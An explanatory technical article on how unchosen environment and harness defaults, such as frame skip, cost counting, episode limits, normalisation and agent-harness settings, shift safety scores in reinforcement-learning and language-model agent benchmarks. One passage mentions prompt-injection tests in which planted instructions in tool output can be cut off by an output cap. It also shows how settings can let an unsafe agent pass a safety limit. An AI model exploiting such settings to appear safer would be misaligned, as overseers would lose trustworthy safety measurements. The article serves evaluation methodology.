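# Hidden environment defaults and how they change reported safety results

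## How a safety score is produced and where defaults enter

A hidden environment default is a setting of a test environment, or of the software around it, that the experimenter never chose, that changed a reported result, and that a reader cannot recover from the report. The problem arises when researchers evaluate AI agents, which are programs that take a series of actions, such as steering a simulated robot or operating a computer through a language model. Researchers test how safely these agents behave by running them many times in an artificial environment and summarising the record in a few safety metrics, numbers meant to measure unsafe behaviour. These metrics depend on the agent and on dozens of settings in the surrounding software, most of which have preset values, so two published scores can differ because of those values.

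### Reward, cost and the constrained problem

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. It acts on an environment, which in most research is a simulator. At each step, the agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation (what the agent gets to see) and a reward (a number that rates progress on the task). An episode is the series of steps from a reset of the environment to the next ending, and its return is the sum of its rewards. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the maintained successor to OpenAI Gym, which was long the standard library for this exchange between agent and environment. The successor's two core functions reset the environment and execute a step.

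Reward alone is a poor way to train an agent to be safe. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a benchmark for safe learning, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine too low in advance, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and the training algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate. This requires a second signal, the cost, which the environment gives separately from the reward when the agent does something unsafe.

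In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this approach as the field's standard. They scored agents on the following problem, where $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$, $T$ is the last step and $\pi$ is the policy:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d$$

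The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many episodes, and $d$ is the cost limit, the largest expected total cost per episode at which an agent counts as safe. The limit applies only to the average, so an agent that incurs no cost in nine episodes and spends 200 steps of the tenth in danger, at a cost of 1 per step, averages 20 and passes a limit of 25. Some stricter versions cap the probability of a high-cost episode or the mean cost of the worst episodes.

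The formula varies between benchmarks. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, defines the problem with discounted costs, so a cost at step $t$ counts only $\gamma^t$ as much as one at the start, for some $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, however long the episode lasts. A limit of 25 on the discounted total is therefore a different requirement from a limit of 25 on the plain sum.

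### How Safety Gym measures and ranks

Safety Gym puts a simulated robot in a cluttered arena. The robot can be Point, which turns and moves on a plane; Car, which has two driven wheels; or Doggo, which has four legs. Its task is to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a goal. The clutter includes hazardous circles on the floor, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two levels of clutter density give 18 environments with constraints. The software draws a new layout for every episode so an agent cannot just memorise a safe path.

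The cost at each step is 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise. In the experiments of Ray and colleagues a robot that touches a vase while standing in a hazard still pays 1, so an episode's total cost is a count of unsafe steps, with no weight for severity. They report three measures:

- the average return per episode;
- the average total cost per episode, which is the quantity under the limit;
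- the cost rate, which is total cost divided by the number of environment steps over the whole of training.

The cost rate includes training because a robot that learns in the real world can do damage then as well as afterwards. Ray and colleagues call this choice of measure "potentially controversial" and concede that a run whose cost fluctuates widely can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a much longer run can have a lower rate despite the same harm early on.

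Their rule for ranking puts every agent that breaks the limit below every agent that keeps it. Between two agents that keep it, after equal training, one is better if it improves on return or cost rate and is no worse on the other. The effect is visible in their own results, which they express relative to PPO, a standard algorithm that ignores cost. CPO, an algorithm built for constraints, kept 78% of PPO's return but also 59% of its excess cost over the limit. PPO-Lagrangian, which is PPO with a penalty on cost that rises while the agent is over the limit, kept 24% of the return and under 3% of the excess. PPO-Lagrangian therefore ranks higher, with less than a third of CPO's return. (For averages over many environments the authors relax the rule and accept a violation "within noise of zero".)

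An agent just under the limit, with an average cost of 24, therefore outranks one just over it, with 26, whatever either achieves at the task. Any setting that shifts costs by a few units near the limit can produce a ranking reversal, where changing only a setting changes which of two methods or models looks safer.

The environment supplies the cost, but Ray and colleagues leave the limit, $d$, to the system's human designer. They chose 25 for their own experiments. How strict that limit is depends on episode length. Their episodes ran for 1,000 steps, so a limit of 25 allows unsafe contact in 2.5% of steps, a cost rate of 0.025.

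### From the simulator to the table

In those results, TRPO-Lagrangian (another algorithm with an adjustable penalty) has a constraint violation of 0.018 across all 18 environments. Much of what produced this number is environment settings. An environment setting is any choice in the environment or test software that affects a result but is not part of the agent or method under test. A default is the value a setting takes when the experimenter does not choose one.

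A safety score starts with a simulation in MuJoCo, a physics engine that moves the robot forward in small increments of time. Frame skip, also called action repeat, is the number of simulator steps for which the software repeats each action the agent chooses. For Atari games, the best-known test bed in the field, *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Castro, 2025) gives 4 as the current default, although the environment's creators used 5. Frame skip determines how often an agent can react. It also makes the word "step" ambiguous, because 200 million Atari frames are only 50 million agent steps at a frame skip of 4. In a safety test, the software must also combine the costs of several simulator steps into one, and the episode total depends on whether it adds them up or keeps a single 0 or 1.

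Defaults also enter through wrappers, which are layers of code around an environment that change its actions, observations, rewards or endings. Castro points out that most Atari agents reach the simulator only through general libraries, each with its own options. *SuperSuit* (2020), a collection of ready-made wrappers, includes frame skipping, resizing, greyscaling, delayed observations, and clipping of actions and rewards. Several of these are observation preprocessing, which changes observations before the agent receives them, for example by scaling, stacking or normalising them. On default settings, an Atari agent sees the last four frames stacked together, each a blend of two raw frames. Safety Gym's designers tried to keep sensor readings small, found that some still took large values, and suggested that shifting and scaling them "may be useful in practice". Such preprocessing affects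 the safety score without changing the cost signal, because how well a robot avoids hazards depends on the inputs it receives.

Episode length is the number of steps after which the software cuts off a run that hasn't already ended. Gymnasium applies a time-limit wrapper by default. The limit bounds the sum that the experimenter compares with $d$, and it can also change what the agent learns. Towers and colleagues distinguish termination, where the state of the task ends the episode, from truncation, where time runs out. Their example is a race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line counts as termination, the agent loses nothing by crossing it on course for a crash. If it counts as truncation, the learning algorithm estimates the rewards that would have followed, so the agent has a reason to drive as though the race continued.

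A seed is the number that starts a random generator and so fixes one course of training or testing. In Safety Gym, random draws determine where the hazards are in each episode, the initial weights of the agent's neural network, and which actions the agent takes.

At the end of the chain, a logger adds up the costs. A Point agent trained for 10 million steps, or 10,000 episodes, and the algorithm updated its policy every 30 episodes. Ray and colleagues took each run's average episode cost, subtracted the limit of 25, and replaced negative results with zero. They then divided by the amount by which the unconstrained PPO agent exceeded the limit in the same environment. The 0.018 score is the mean of 54 such figures, from 18 environments with three seeds each. Because negative results become zero, a very cautious run cannot offset a dangerous one. The division also makes the same overshoot count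 more in environments where PPO exceeded the limit only slightly.

Environments with the same name can have different settings. Ji and colleagues adjusted the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them from oscillating, so each name now refers to two somewhat different robots. Such ambiguity is a good reason to follow Towers and colleagues' recommendation to assign a new version number whenever a change alters an environment's behaviour.

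### The same path for a language-model agent

When the agent is a language model, the harness takes over the role of the wrappers. The harness, which some papers call a scaffold, is the software that builds the model's context, runs its tools and determines when it stops. The usual safety metric is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which an agent carries out the harmful action the test is designed to induce. *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark by Andriushchenko and colleagues that gives agents tools and harmful requests, uses a finer scale. A second language model, the judge, grades each run against a rubric and returns a harm score between 0 and 1.

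A run starts with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness places before the request. Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes a general-purpose agent. The agent's default prompt, given in UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, describes the model as a helpful assistant trying to submit the best possible answer. This wording is innocuous in a test of skill, but it favours compliance in a test of whether the model will decline a request.

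The model then calls tools, and the harness runs them and returns the output. Inspect caps that output at 16 kilobytes by default, according to UK AISI's *Options*. If a tester planted a malicious instruction in the text that the cap removes, it can't influence the model. If the model replies without calling a tool, the standard agent sends it a message that begins "Please proceed to the next step". This message is meant for models that omit a tool call by mistake, but a written refusal also lacks a tool call, so a model that refuses may be told to continue. How such a run is scored depends on the benchmark. In *AgentHarm*, a refusal at any point marks the task as refused, while the harm score reflects what the agent went on to do.

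A step limit, the counterpart of episode length, caps the number of messages, model calls or tokens (the word fragments models read and write). UK AISI's *Setting Limits* states that Inspect still scores a run that hits a limit, nearly always as incorrect. This rule is conservative for a test of ability, but where the "correct" outcome is a completed attack, it makes an agent look safer merely because the agent hit the limit.

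Temperature controls how much randomness enters the model's choice of words. Some models also have a setting for how much they reason before they answer, and its default varies by provider and model. Inspect can pass a seed to only some providers. The same command can therefore test two models under different conditions without anyone intending it.

Finally, the scorer turns the transcript into a number. It may be a simple text match or a judge model with its own prompt and defaults. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) adds answer format to the list, since multiple-choice and free-text benchmarks need different scorers.

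UK AISI's *Task Configuration* lists four places where any of these values can be set, each overriding the one before: the task's own code, changes that a program makes to the task, environment variables on the user's machine, and options typed at the command line. Inspect reads the environment variables from a settings file, and searches parent folders if the current one has none. That file tends to contain passwords for model providers, so users should keep it out of shared code. A temperature set there will therefore affect every result in the project but be missing from the published repository, although the run logs preserve some settings, such as the token limit.

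### When a default counts as hidden

A hidden default is a default that affected a result and cannot be learned from the report of that result. This definition excludes values that the experimenter chose, even if the paper documents them badly, and defaults that the paper discloses. The cost limit of 25 in Safety Gym, for example, was both chosen and reported. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses *AgentHarm*, states that it kept the benchmark's default judge, GPT-4o, so that default is not hidden.

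It is less obvious how much a report must contain. The paper, its appendices and the code released with it should all count as part of the report. Naming a library's exact version is enough if the authors also list any defaults they changed. The library's name alone won't do, because maintainers change defaults between versions.

Showing that the default affected the result is the hardest part, and usually requires a second run with a different value. Until someone does that run, an omitted setting is an unreported default that may be harmless.

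### Shared settings, confounds and noise

When one method has a lower cost than another, the effect of an environment setting on that finding depends on how the setting varied across the comparison.

If all the methods shared the setting, the comparison is fair at that value but may not hold at others. The five algorithms in Safety Gym's baseline all ran with a limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps. Their order might differ under a limit of 5, but those runs can't show whether it would.

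A setting is a confound if it differed between the methods being compared and could itself explain the gap in their scores. Defaults easily create confounds because they vary between libraries. In Atari games with several lives, for example, an option ends the episode whenever the player loses a life. Castro found that this option is off by default in Dopamine and Gymnasium but on by default in CleanRL and Stable-Baselines3, so a researcher who keeps the defaults in Dopamine is training on a different problem from one who keeps them in CleanRL. Castro's measurements show a difference in game scores, but they don't test safety. A confound can also be deliberate and disclosed. *AgentHarm* appended an extra prompt for Llama-3.1 alone and printed it, so readers can discount that model's score or repeat the test without the prompt.

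Scores vary randomly even when every setting is equal, because different seeds produce different layouts, initial networks and sampled words. More runs reduce this noise but don't remove a confound. If the methods were run with different settings, using fifty seeds per method instead of three would only measure the combined effect of method and setting more precisely.

Ji and colleagues compared their own PPO-Lagrangian code with OpenAI's earlier code on the Point robot's first Goal environment, with a cost limit of 25. The average cost was 1.50 times the limit with their code and 0.77 times the limit with OpenAI's. Under Safety Gym's ranking rule, PPO-Lagrangian is therefore unsafe in one library and safe in the other. The difference could come from an implementation detail, a setting that the two libraries fill in differently, or the luck of a few seeds, and these explanations are hard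 to separate after the fact. If someone matched the settings and ran enough seeds, any remaining gap would come from the implementations.

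## What arithmetic shows about frame skip, episode length and preprocessing

Even with a complete record of a simulated run, including every position of the robot, every action and every moment in a hazard, the safety score depends on how the software counts those moments. A difference that comes from counting alone is a bookkeeping effect, and arithmetic gives its size without a new experiment. A behavioural effect is a change in what the agent does, such as a slower reaction to an obstacle. Frame skip can cause both at once. The runs in the examples use made-up figures except where a source supplies the numbers.

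### Counting a hazard when actions repeat

A robot runs for 1,000 simulator steps and spends 40 of them in a hazard, each of which adds a cost of 1. The frame skip is 4, so the agent makes 250 decisions. The unsafe steps come in ten blocks of four, and each block coincides with one decision. If the software adds up the cost of every simulator step, the episode's total cost is 40, which exceeds a limit of 25. If it records a single 0 or 1 per decision, or reads the cost only on the last of the four repeats, the total is 10, which is within the limit.

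The last two methods agree here only because the blocks line up with the decisions. Other timings of the same 40 unsafe steps separate them:

| How the 40 unsafe steps fall | Summed | Once per decision | Last repeat only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten blocks of four, each matching one decision | 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten blocks of four, each starting halfway through a decision | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 single steps in 40 decisions, none on the last repeat | 40 | 40 | 0 |
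| 40 single steps in 40 decisions, all on the last repeat | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Only the sum is independent of timing. Counting once per decision favours robots that linger in hazards over robots that touch them briefly. If a second robot makes 24 one-step contacts, each in a separate decision, its summed cost is 24 and it passes, while the lingering robot's is 40 and it fails. Counted once per decision, both pass, and the lingering robot has the lower cost, 10 against 24. If the two earn equal reward, the change in counting alone reverses their ranking.

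Software libraries differ in how they handle costs when an action is repeated. OmniSafe (2023), a library for safe reinforcement learning, has an action-repeat wrapper that adds up costs as well as rewards. General-purpose wrappers usually have no separate place for a cost. Safety Gym returns its cost in a dictionary called `info`, separate from the reward. According to Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, the library's frame-skip wrapper repeats each action four times by default, sums the rewards, and returns only the `info` from the last repeat. Gymnasium adapted its skipping wrapper from this one and kept the behaviour. A cost in `info` would therefore count on only one step in four while the reward counted on all four, making any agent that trades safety for reward look safer than it is.

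Both wrappers also blend the last two observations, which suits Atari images better than robot sensors, so few people are likely to use them with Safety Gym. Gymnasium 1.3.0 added a simpler wrapper, listed under *Action Wrappers*, that does no blending and returns the accumulated reward with the final observation. According to the documentation of EvoRL, another library, its action-repeat wrapper accumulates only reward, and anyone who wants other metrics must add the code.

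Safety Gym can also add up the costs of different kinds of hazard or, as Ray and colleagues did, assign a cost of 1 to each unsafe step, however many kinds are involved. If a robot has 20 unsafe steps and meets two kinds of hazard at once on 10 of them, the episode's total cost is 30 under the first method, which exceeds a limit of 25, and 20 under the second, which doesn't.

Discounted costs bring one more complication. Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues (2021), in *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning*, proved that frame skip leaves the value of a fixed course of behaviour unchanged if the software groups the rewards correctly. The same algebra works for costs. With frame skip $k$ and discount factor $\gamma$,

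$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}c_t=\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(\gamma^{k})^{i}\left(c_{ki}+\gamma c_{ki+1}+\dots+\gamma^{k-1}c_{ki+k-1}\right)$$

With a frame skip of $k$, the discount between decisions must be $\gamma^k$, and the costs within each decision must be discounted too. For a robot that is unsafe at every step, with $\gamma = 0.99$, the correct total is 100. An experimenter who switches to a frame skip of 4 but leaves the discount at 0.99 per decision gets 400. In *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) changed the discount to $\gamma^k$ but summed within each decision without discounting. That would give 101.5 here, a negligible error.

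Small shifts in measured cost matter because good agents tend to end up close to the limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that when some unsafe policy earns more reward than any safe one, the best safe policy in a slightly enlarged class of policies has an expected cost exactly equal to the limit. Any change in how cost is counted that raises this policy's expected cost therefore makes it unsafe.

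### What a limit means when episodes differ in length

Halving the episode length from Safety Gym's 1,000 steps to 500 doubles the share of unsafe steps that a limit of 25 allows, from 2.5% to 5%. The general relation follows from the definitions. Let a training run contain $N$ episodes, $M$ steps and a total cost $C$. The cost rate is $\rho = C/M$ and the average episode length is $\bar{T} = M/N$, so the average cost per episode is

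$$\frac{C}{N}=\frac{C}{M}\cdot\frac{M}{N}=\rho\,\bar{T}$$

The average episode therefore stays within the limit $d$ exactly when $\rho\,\bar{T}\le d$, which Ray and colleagues give as one reason to report the cost rate. Two papers can use the same $d$ and still require different degrees of safety. *SCPO* (2023), which introduces a safe-learning algorithm, sets a limit of 25 for two tasks with episodes of at most 250 steps. If each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, that limit allows up to 10% of the steps in a full-length episode to be unsafe.

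The number 25 is still in use. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it to every Safety Gymnasium task. After longer training on PointGoal, one of the paper's agents averaged a cost of 23.3 and another 30.3, so only the first counted as feasible. Doubling the tolerated share of unsafe steps at the same episode length would mean a limit of 50, and both recorded averages would pass. (Retraining under the new limit would change the averages too.)

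The order of two wrappers can also change episode length by accident. OmniSafe's time limit counts calls to the environment it wraps. With a limit of 1,000 and a frame skip of 4, a time limit inside the action-repeat wrapper ends the episode after 1,000 simulator steps, while one outside it counts decisions and allows up to 4,000 simulator steps. A robot that is unsafe in 1% of simulator steps has a summed cost of 10 in the shorter episode and 40 in the longer one. EvoRL's documentation warns of a related mistake and says to divide the episode length by the action repeat when setting the length of a test run.

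Some safety metrics ask only whether a run contained any violation. If each step carries an independent chance $p$ of one, the share of runs with at least one violation after $T$ steps is

$$1-(1-p)^{T}$$

With $p = 0.001$, this gives at least one violation in about 22% of 250-step runs and 63% of 1,000-step runs. Expected cost grows in proportion to run length, but the share of violating runs grows more slowly because a run with several violations counts only once. An agent with three times the risk per step violates in 53% of 250-step runs, so it looks safer than the original agent tested for 1,000 steps. These figures rely on the strong assumption that violations are independent. If violations came in blocks of four at the same average rate, the 1,000-step figure would also be about 22%.

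Runs that end early cause the opposite problem, because a dangerous agent may not last long enough to build up a high cost. A walking robot that is unsafe in 10% of steps but falls over after 200 has an episode cost of 20, within the limit. A steadier robot that is unsafe in 3% of steps and survives all 1,000 has a cost of 30 and fails. By cost rate, the steadier robot does better, at 0.03 compared with 0.10.

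The distortion is greatest when the environment ends the episode at the first violation. The total cost of an episode then cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 25 is always met. For the agent with $p = 0.001$ and a maximum of 1,000 steps, the average episode lasts 632 steps and has a total cost of 0.632. Dividing the average cost by the average length gives 0.001, the risk per step, which the episode total alone does not show.

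### A worked SafeLife score

SafeLife is a grid world that tests whether agents damage things no one told them to protect. It follows the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies depending on its neighbours. The agent earns reward for adding or removing cells in marked places, while fragile green patterns nearby have no effect on the reward. In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) measured side effects by comparing the final board with the board as it would have developed without the agent. They reported this safety score separately from the task score.

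A later benchmark page, Partnership on AI's *SafeLife*, combines them:

$$\text{score}=75\,(\text{reward})+25\left(1-\frac{\text{length}}{1000}\right)-200\,(\text{side effects})$$

Reward is the fraction of the available reward that the agent collected. Length is the average number of steps per level, with a cutoff at 1,000. Side effects is the proportion of existing patterns that the agent disrupted. A perfect agent scores near 100 and one that does nothing scores 0.

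In Weights & Biases' *SafeLife Benchmark Experiments*, an agent trained for 6 million steps to build patterns still needed around 800 steps per level and collected about 0.3 of the reward. Those figures give 22.5 points for reward and 5 for speed. If we assume for illustration that the agent disrupted 10% of the patterns, it would lose 20 points and score 7.5.

At a frame skip of 4, the same 800 steps take 200 decisions. If the software records the number of decisions as the episode length, the speed term rises from 5 to 20 and the score from 7.5 to 22.5, although the final board is identical. A second agent that collected the same reward in the same time but disrupted 15% of the patterns would score 12.5 under this count, which is higher than the first agent's original 7.5 even though the second agent did 50% more damage.

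Under the formula, finishing 80 steps sooner earns 2 points, which exactly offsets the penalty for disrupting one more percent of the patterns. The total score therefore mixes task performance with safety, and only the side-effects term measures safety by itself.

Other settings change the score of an agent that does nothing. If a tester shortens the cutoff to 500 steps but keeps 1,000 in the formula, that agent earns 12.5 points instead of 0. The choice of comparison board matters more. Wainwright and Eckersley point out that a comparison with the starting board counts all natural change as a side effect. If 10% of the patterns would have died anyway, the inactive agent would score −20 by that method. The standard method still leaves some noise. On levels with random cell growth, Partnership on AI says that a perfect agent may show side effects of up to about 0.03, which would lower its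 score by 6 points.

### Disturbances in normalised units

Normalising a sensor reading means subtracting the sensor's average and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma$, which measures how much its readings vary. In Gymnasium's example, a cart balancing a pole ends an episode with a position of 0.15 and a speed of 1.72. After normalisation these become 2.01 and 1.57, a more convenient range for a neural network.

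Normalisation matters in robustness tests, where a tester disturbs what the agent sees, usually by up to some size $\epsilon$, and checks whether it still behaves well. Adding $\epsilon$ to a normalised reading is the same as adding $\epsilon\sigma$ to the raw one, where $\sigma$ is the spread of the readings. If a distance sensor has a spread of 2 metres and a speed sensor has a spread of 0.1 metres per second, an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 in normalised units moves the distance by 20 centimetres and the speed by 1 centimetre per second. In raw units, it moves them by 10 centimetres and 10 centimetres per second. Two papers could therefore both report a disturbance of 0.1 and have run quite different tests.

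*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) uses normalised units in its MuJoCo experiments, which measure reward and therefore task performance. Liu and colleagues carry the idea over to safety and measure how much a disturbance raises cost. They bound the extra expected cost from disturbing a single observation by

$$2L\epsilon\left(p_s C_m+\frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

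Here $L$ is how sharply the agent's choice of action changes with the observation, $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state at the next step, and $C_m$ is the largest possible cost per step. For a single sensor, switching to normalised units divides $\epsilon$ by $\sigma$ and multiplies $L$ by $\sigma$, so the bound for a given physical disturbance stays the same. It is a mistake to treat the same value of $\epsilon$ in different units as the same disturbance. When several sensors have different spreads, no single $\epsilon$ in raw units is equivalent to a single $\epsilon$ in normalised units.

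The spread also depends on the agent's history, since the software usually estimates it from the agent's readings so far. An agent that roams widely might have a position spread of 2 metres, while a cautious one that stays near its starting point might have a spread of 0.5 metres. With the same $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the roaming agent faces errors of 20 centimetres and the cautious one faces errors of 5 centimetres, so identical settings give the cautious agent an easier test.

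Normalisation can also change behaviour. Gymnasium's wrapper keeps updating its averages by default, even during testing, and its documentation warns that a newly created wrapper won't normalise correctly. Suppose a robot learned to brake when its normalised distance to an obstacle fell below −1. In training, the average distance was 2 metres and the standard deviation was 1, so an obstacle at 0.5 metres normalised to −1.5 and the robot braked. In a cluttered test arena, a new wrapper has an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so the same distance normalises to −0.5 and the robot doesn't brake. OmniSafe's documentation tells users to load the saved normaliser along with the saved agent.

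OmniSafe can also normalise the cost during training while logging the original. A limit of 25 unsafe steps makes sense only for the original cost. If a normaliser subtracts the average cost, a steady agent's normalised costs add up to about zero, however dangerous the agent is.

### Training budgets in frames or decisions

At a frame skip of 4, a training budget of "10 million steps" can mean 10 million simulator steps or, if it counts the agent's decisions, 40 million. The organisers of a competition on the Procgen video games had to make a rule about this. AIcrowd's *Timesteps budget when using frameskip* explains that the budget of 8 million steps referred to the underlying game, so an agent that skipped every other frame had to stop after 4 million decisions. The organisers invalidated submissions that exceeded the budget. The competition measured task performance, specifically how well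 agents learn from limited data.

In safety research, the training budget also determines how much harm can happen during training. A robot that is unsafe in 2% of simulator steps accumulates 200,000 unsafe steps if "10 million" refers to simulator steps, and 800,000 if it refers to agent decisions with a frame skip of 4.

The robot's cost rate also depends on the unit. Its summed cost is 0.02 per simulator step and 0.08 per decision. Safety Gym's threshold of 0.025 is per step, for an episode of 1,000 steps. If the same episode contains 250 decisions, the equivalent threshold is 0.1 per decision, and the robot passes either way, since 0.02 × 1,000 and 0.08 × 250 both equal 20. The result is wrong only when the rate and the threshold use different units. For example, comparing 0.08 per decision with 0.025 per step makes the robot appear to fail badly.

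Multiplying the number of decisions by the frame skip can overstate the number of simulator steps. OmniSafe's wrapper stops repeating an action when the episode ends or the robot reaches a goal, so at a frame skip of 4, 250 decisions may cover fewer than 1,000 steps. An exact conversion requires the number of steps taken for each decision, which the wrapper records.

Ray and colleagues concede that long runs dilute early harm, and this dilution can turn a failing result into a passing one. Suppose a robot is unsafe in 10% of its first million steps and in 1% afterwards. After 2 million steps its cost rate is 0.055, more than twice the threshold. After 10 million steps the rate is 0.019, which passes, even though the number of unsafe steps has grown from 110,000 to 190,000. Cost rates are therefore comparable only between runs with the same number of simulator steps.

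### When the behaviour changes as well

Frame skip slows a robot's reactions, and recounting can't correct for that. If a robot moves at 1 metre per second and each simulator step lasts 10 milliseconds, it covers 1 centimetre between decisions without frame skip and 4 centimetres with a frame skip of 4. If an obstacle appears just after a decision, the robot moves that much closer to it before it can respond.

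Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues give this loss a formal measure, the price of inertia. It is the largest amount of future reward that an agent can lose, in any situation, by repeating one action once more before it goes back to acting optimally. If $\Delta$ is this price, the loss from a frame skip of $k$ is at most

$$\Delta\,\frac{1-\gamma^{k-1}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{k})}$$

The bound on the loss is zero without frame skip and about $75\Delta$ with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $k = 4$, though the authors expect the actual loss to be smaller in most tasks. They also calculated the best routes through a grid with pits and found that the routes for frame skips of 1 and 3 differ mainly near the pits, which are harder to avoid at 3. The pits reduce reward and have no separate cost signal, so this is strictly a result about task performance, but they would be just as hard to avoid if they had one.

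A longer frame skip can also help an agent learn, because it has fewer decisions to get right, so it may make the agent's behaviour safer or less safe. The way the software counts unsafe steps can then hide this effect. For example, an agent might spend 24 simulator steps in hazards without frame skip. Retrained with a frame skip of 4, it might react more slowly and spend 40 steps in hazards, covering exactly ten decisions. If the software counts once per decision, the reported count falls from 24 to 10. The change in behaviour added 16 unsafe steps and the counting method removed 30, so the published number would show an improvement even though the agent had become more dangerous. Counting every unsafe simulator step in both runs would reveal the increase.

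Most of these examples use numbers chosen to fall on opposite sides of a limit. They show that a setting can reverse a safety verdict, but not how often it does. That depends on how long real agents stay in hazards, how close their costs come to the limit, and which wrappers researchers combine.

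## Controlled experiments on environment settings in reinforcement learning

Researchers can recount the results of a finished run with arithmetic, but they have to train or test agents again to find out how a setting changes behaviour. The cleanest method is to change one setting, keep everything else fixed and repeat each version with several seeds. Experiments of roughly this kind have found large effects on how well agents play Atari games and control simulated robots. Nearly all measured return, so they are evidence about task performance. Only a handful counted collisions or costs, and no published experiment appears to have varied frame skip or episode length on Safety-Gymnasium and reported the effect on cost.

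### Atari settings that change the problem

Castro ran the most direct tests, using DQN, a 2015 algorithm that combines reinforcement learning with deep neural networks to play arcade games. The experiments varied four settings: frame skip, the number of stacked frames, the joystick actions available to the agent, and whether losing a life ends the episode. Castro ran each version with five random seeds. The frame skip and stacking tests used Atari-5, five games that other researchers had selected because scores on them predict scores on the full Atari collection.

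The results are learning curves with 95% confidence bands. Castro describes the effects as big or large but doesn't quantify them. Game score is the only measure, so the experiments can't show whether any setting made an agent more careful.

Castro concludes that these settings are part of the problem the agent is solving. The standard model of such a problem, a Markov decision process, has five parts: the states, the available actions, the probabilities of the starting states, the rewards, and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. In Atari, software options affect all five, although papers describe algorithms in terms of these parts as if the environment fixed them.

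Frame skip and stacking affect the states. In a Markov decision process, the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A single Atari image doesn't, because it shows where a ball is but not which way it is moving. With a frame skip of 4 and a stack of 4, the agent's input spans 16 raw frames, but the agent never receives half of them and must infer what they showed, which makes the problem partially observable. The large effect of stacking is evidence that the images aren't complete states, since stacking more of them would add nothing if they were.

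The action set differs between games. The console has 18 joystick events, but most libraries remove the ones that duplicate others in a given game, which leaves 8 in Phoenix. Pong and Breakout originally used a paddle controller that turned smoothly, and the software replaced it with a few discrete moves. These changes can make a game easier or harder than its designers intended.

Ending the episode when the player loses a life, instead of letting play continue, changes the transition rule, so the agent learns that no reward follows a lost life.

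Libraries still differ on whether an episode ends by default when the agent loses a life. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* (2017), which describes an attempt to rebuild DQN, reports that the original paper mentioned this rule only briefly, although it was essential to matching the published performance. A learner without the rule caught up about halfway through training, but with much higher variance. Under the rule, how well one episode goes determines where the next one starts. A Breakout player who breaks many bricks before losing a life, for example, begins the next "episode" with few bricks left. The rule also gives the agent a direct signal that dying is bad, which a robot in the real world may not get.

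The experiments did not vary two other defaults. Most libraries begin each episode with a random number of idle actions, up to 30, to vary the starting state. They also clip rewards to between −1 and 1, so the agent can't distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000. If a designer penalized a serious collision with a reward of −1,000, clipping would reduce the penalty to −1, the same as losing a single point. A separate cost signal avoids this problem, as long as no wrapper clips it too.

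The choice of games can also change how algorithms rank. Castro compared DQN with Rainbow, a later algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN, on different subsets of Atari games with five seeds per game. Which of the two ranked higher depended on the subset. The settings within each game stayed the same, so the reversal came from which games Castro averaged over.

### Random repeats

An Atari console is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same game. An agent could therefore score well by memorising a sequence of moves without looking at the screen. In 2018 Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions to prevent this. With some probability, the environment repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. Castro lists 0.25 as the current default probability.

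Frame skip delays an agent's response by a predictable amount, while sticky actions delay it at random. If the previous action repeats with probability 0.25, independently at each step, a new action has a 1 in 64 chance of failing to take effect three times in a row. An agent that needs to dodge something therefore has to act early enough to allow for such delays. On a deterministic console, it can dodge at the last moment every time, because an escape that worked once will always work. Sticky actions are therefore closer to what a safety test should require, but they were meant to make game scores more meaningful, and the evidence about them concerns those scores.

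### Frame skip, time limits and normalisation in simulated robots

In the largest study of such choices, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained more than 250,000 agents on five simulated walking and hopping robots. They built a single program with over 50 options, most for the learning algorithm and a few for the environment. They grouped options that might interact and varied the options in each group together, drawing random values for them and leaving the rest at a competitive baseline. They ran each combination with three seeds and scored it by its median return, averaged over the course of training so that fast learners scored higher.

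For each value of an option, they then reported the 95th percentile of the scores. This is roughly the best result a researcher could expect after trying 20 random combinations of the other options in the group. The method is useful in practice, but it can hide effects that changing one option at a time would reveal. For example, if a frame skip of 2 hurts an agent with the standard learning rate but not one with a lower rate, tuning removes the difference, but researchers who keep the defaults would still get worse results.

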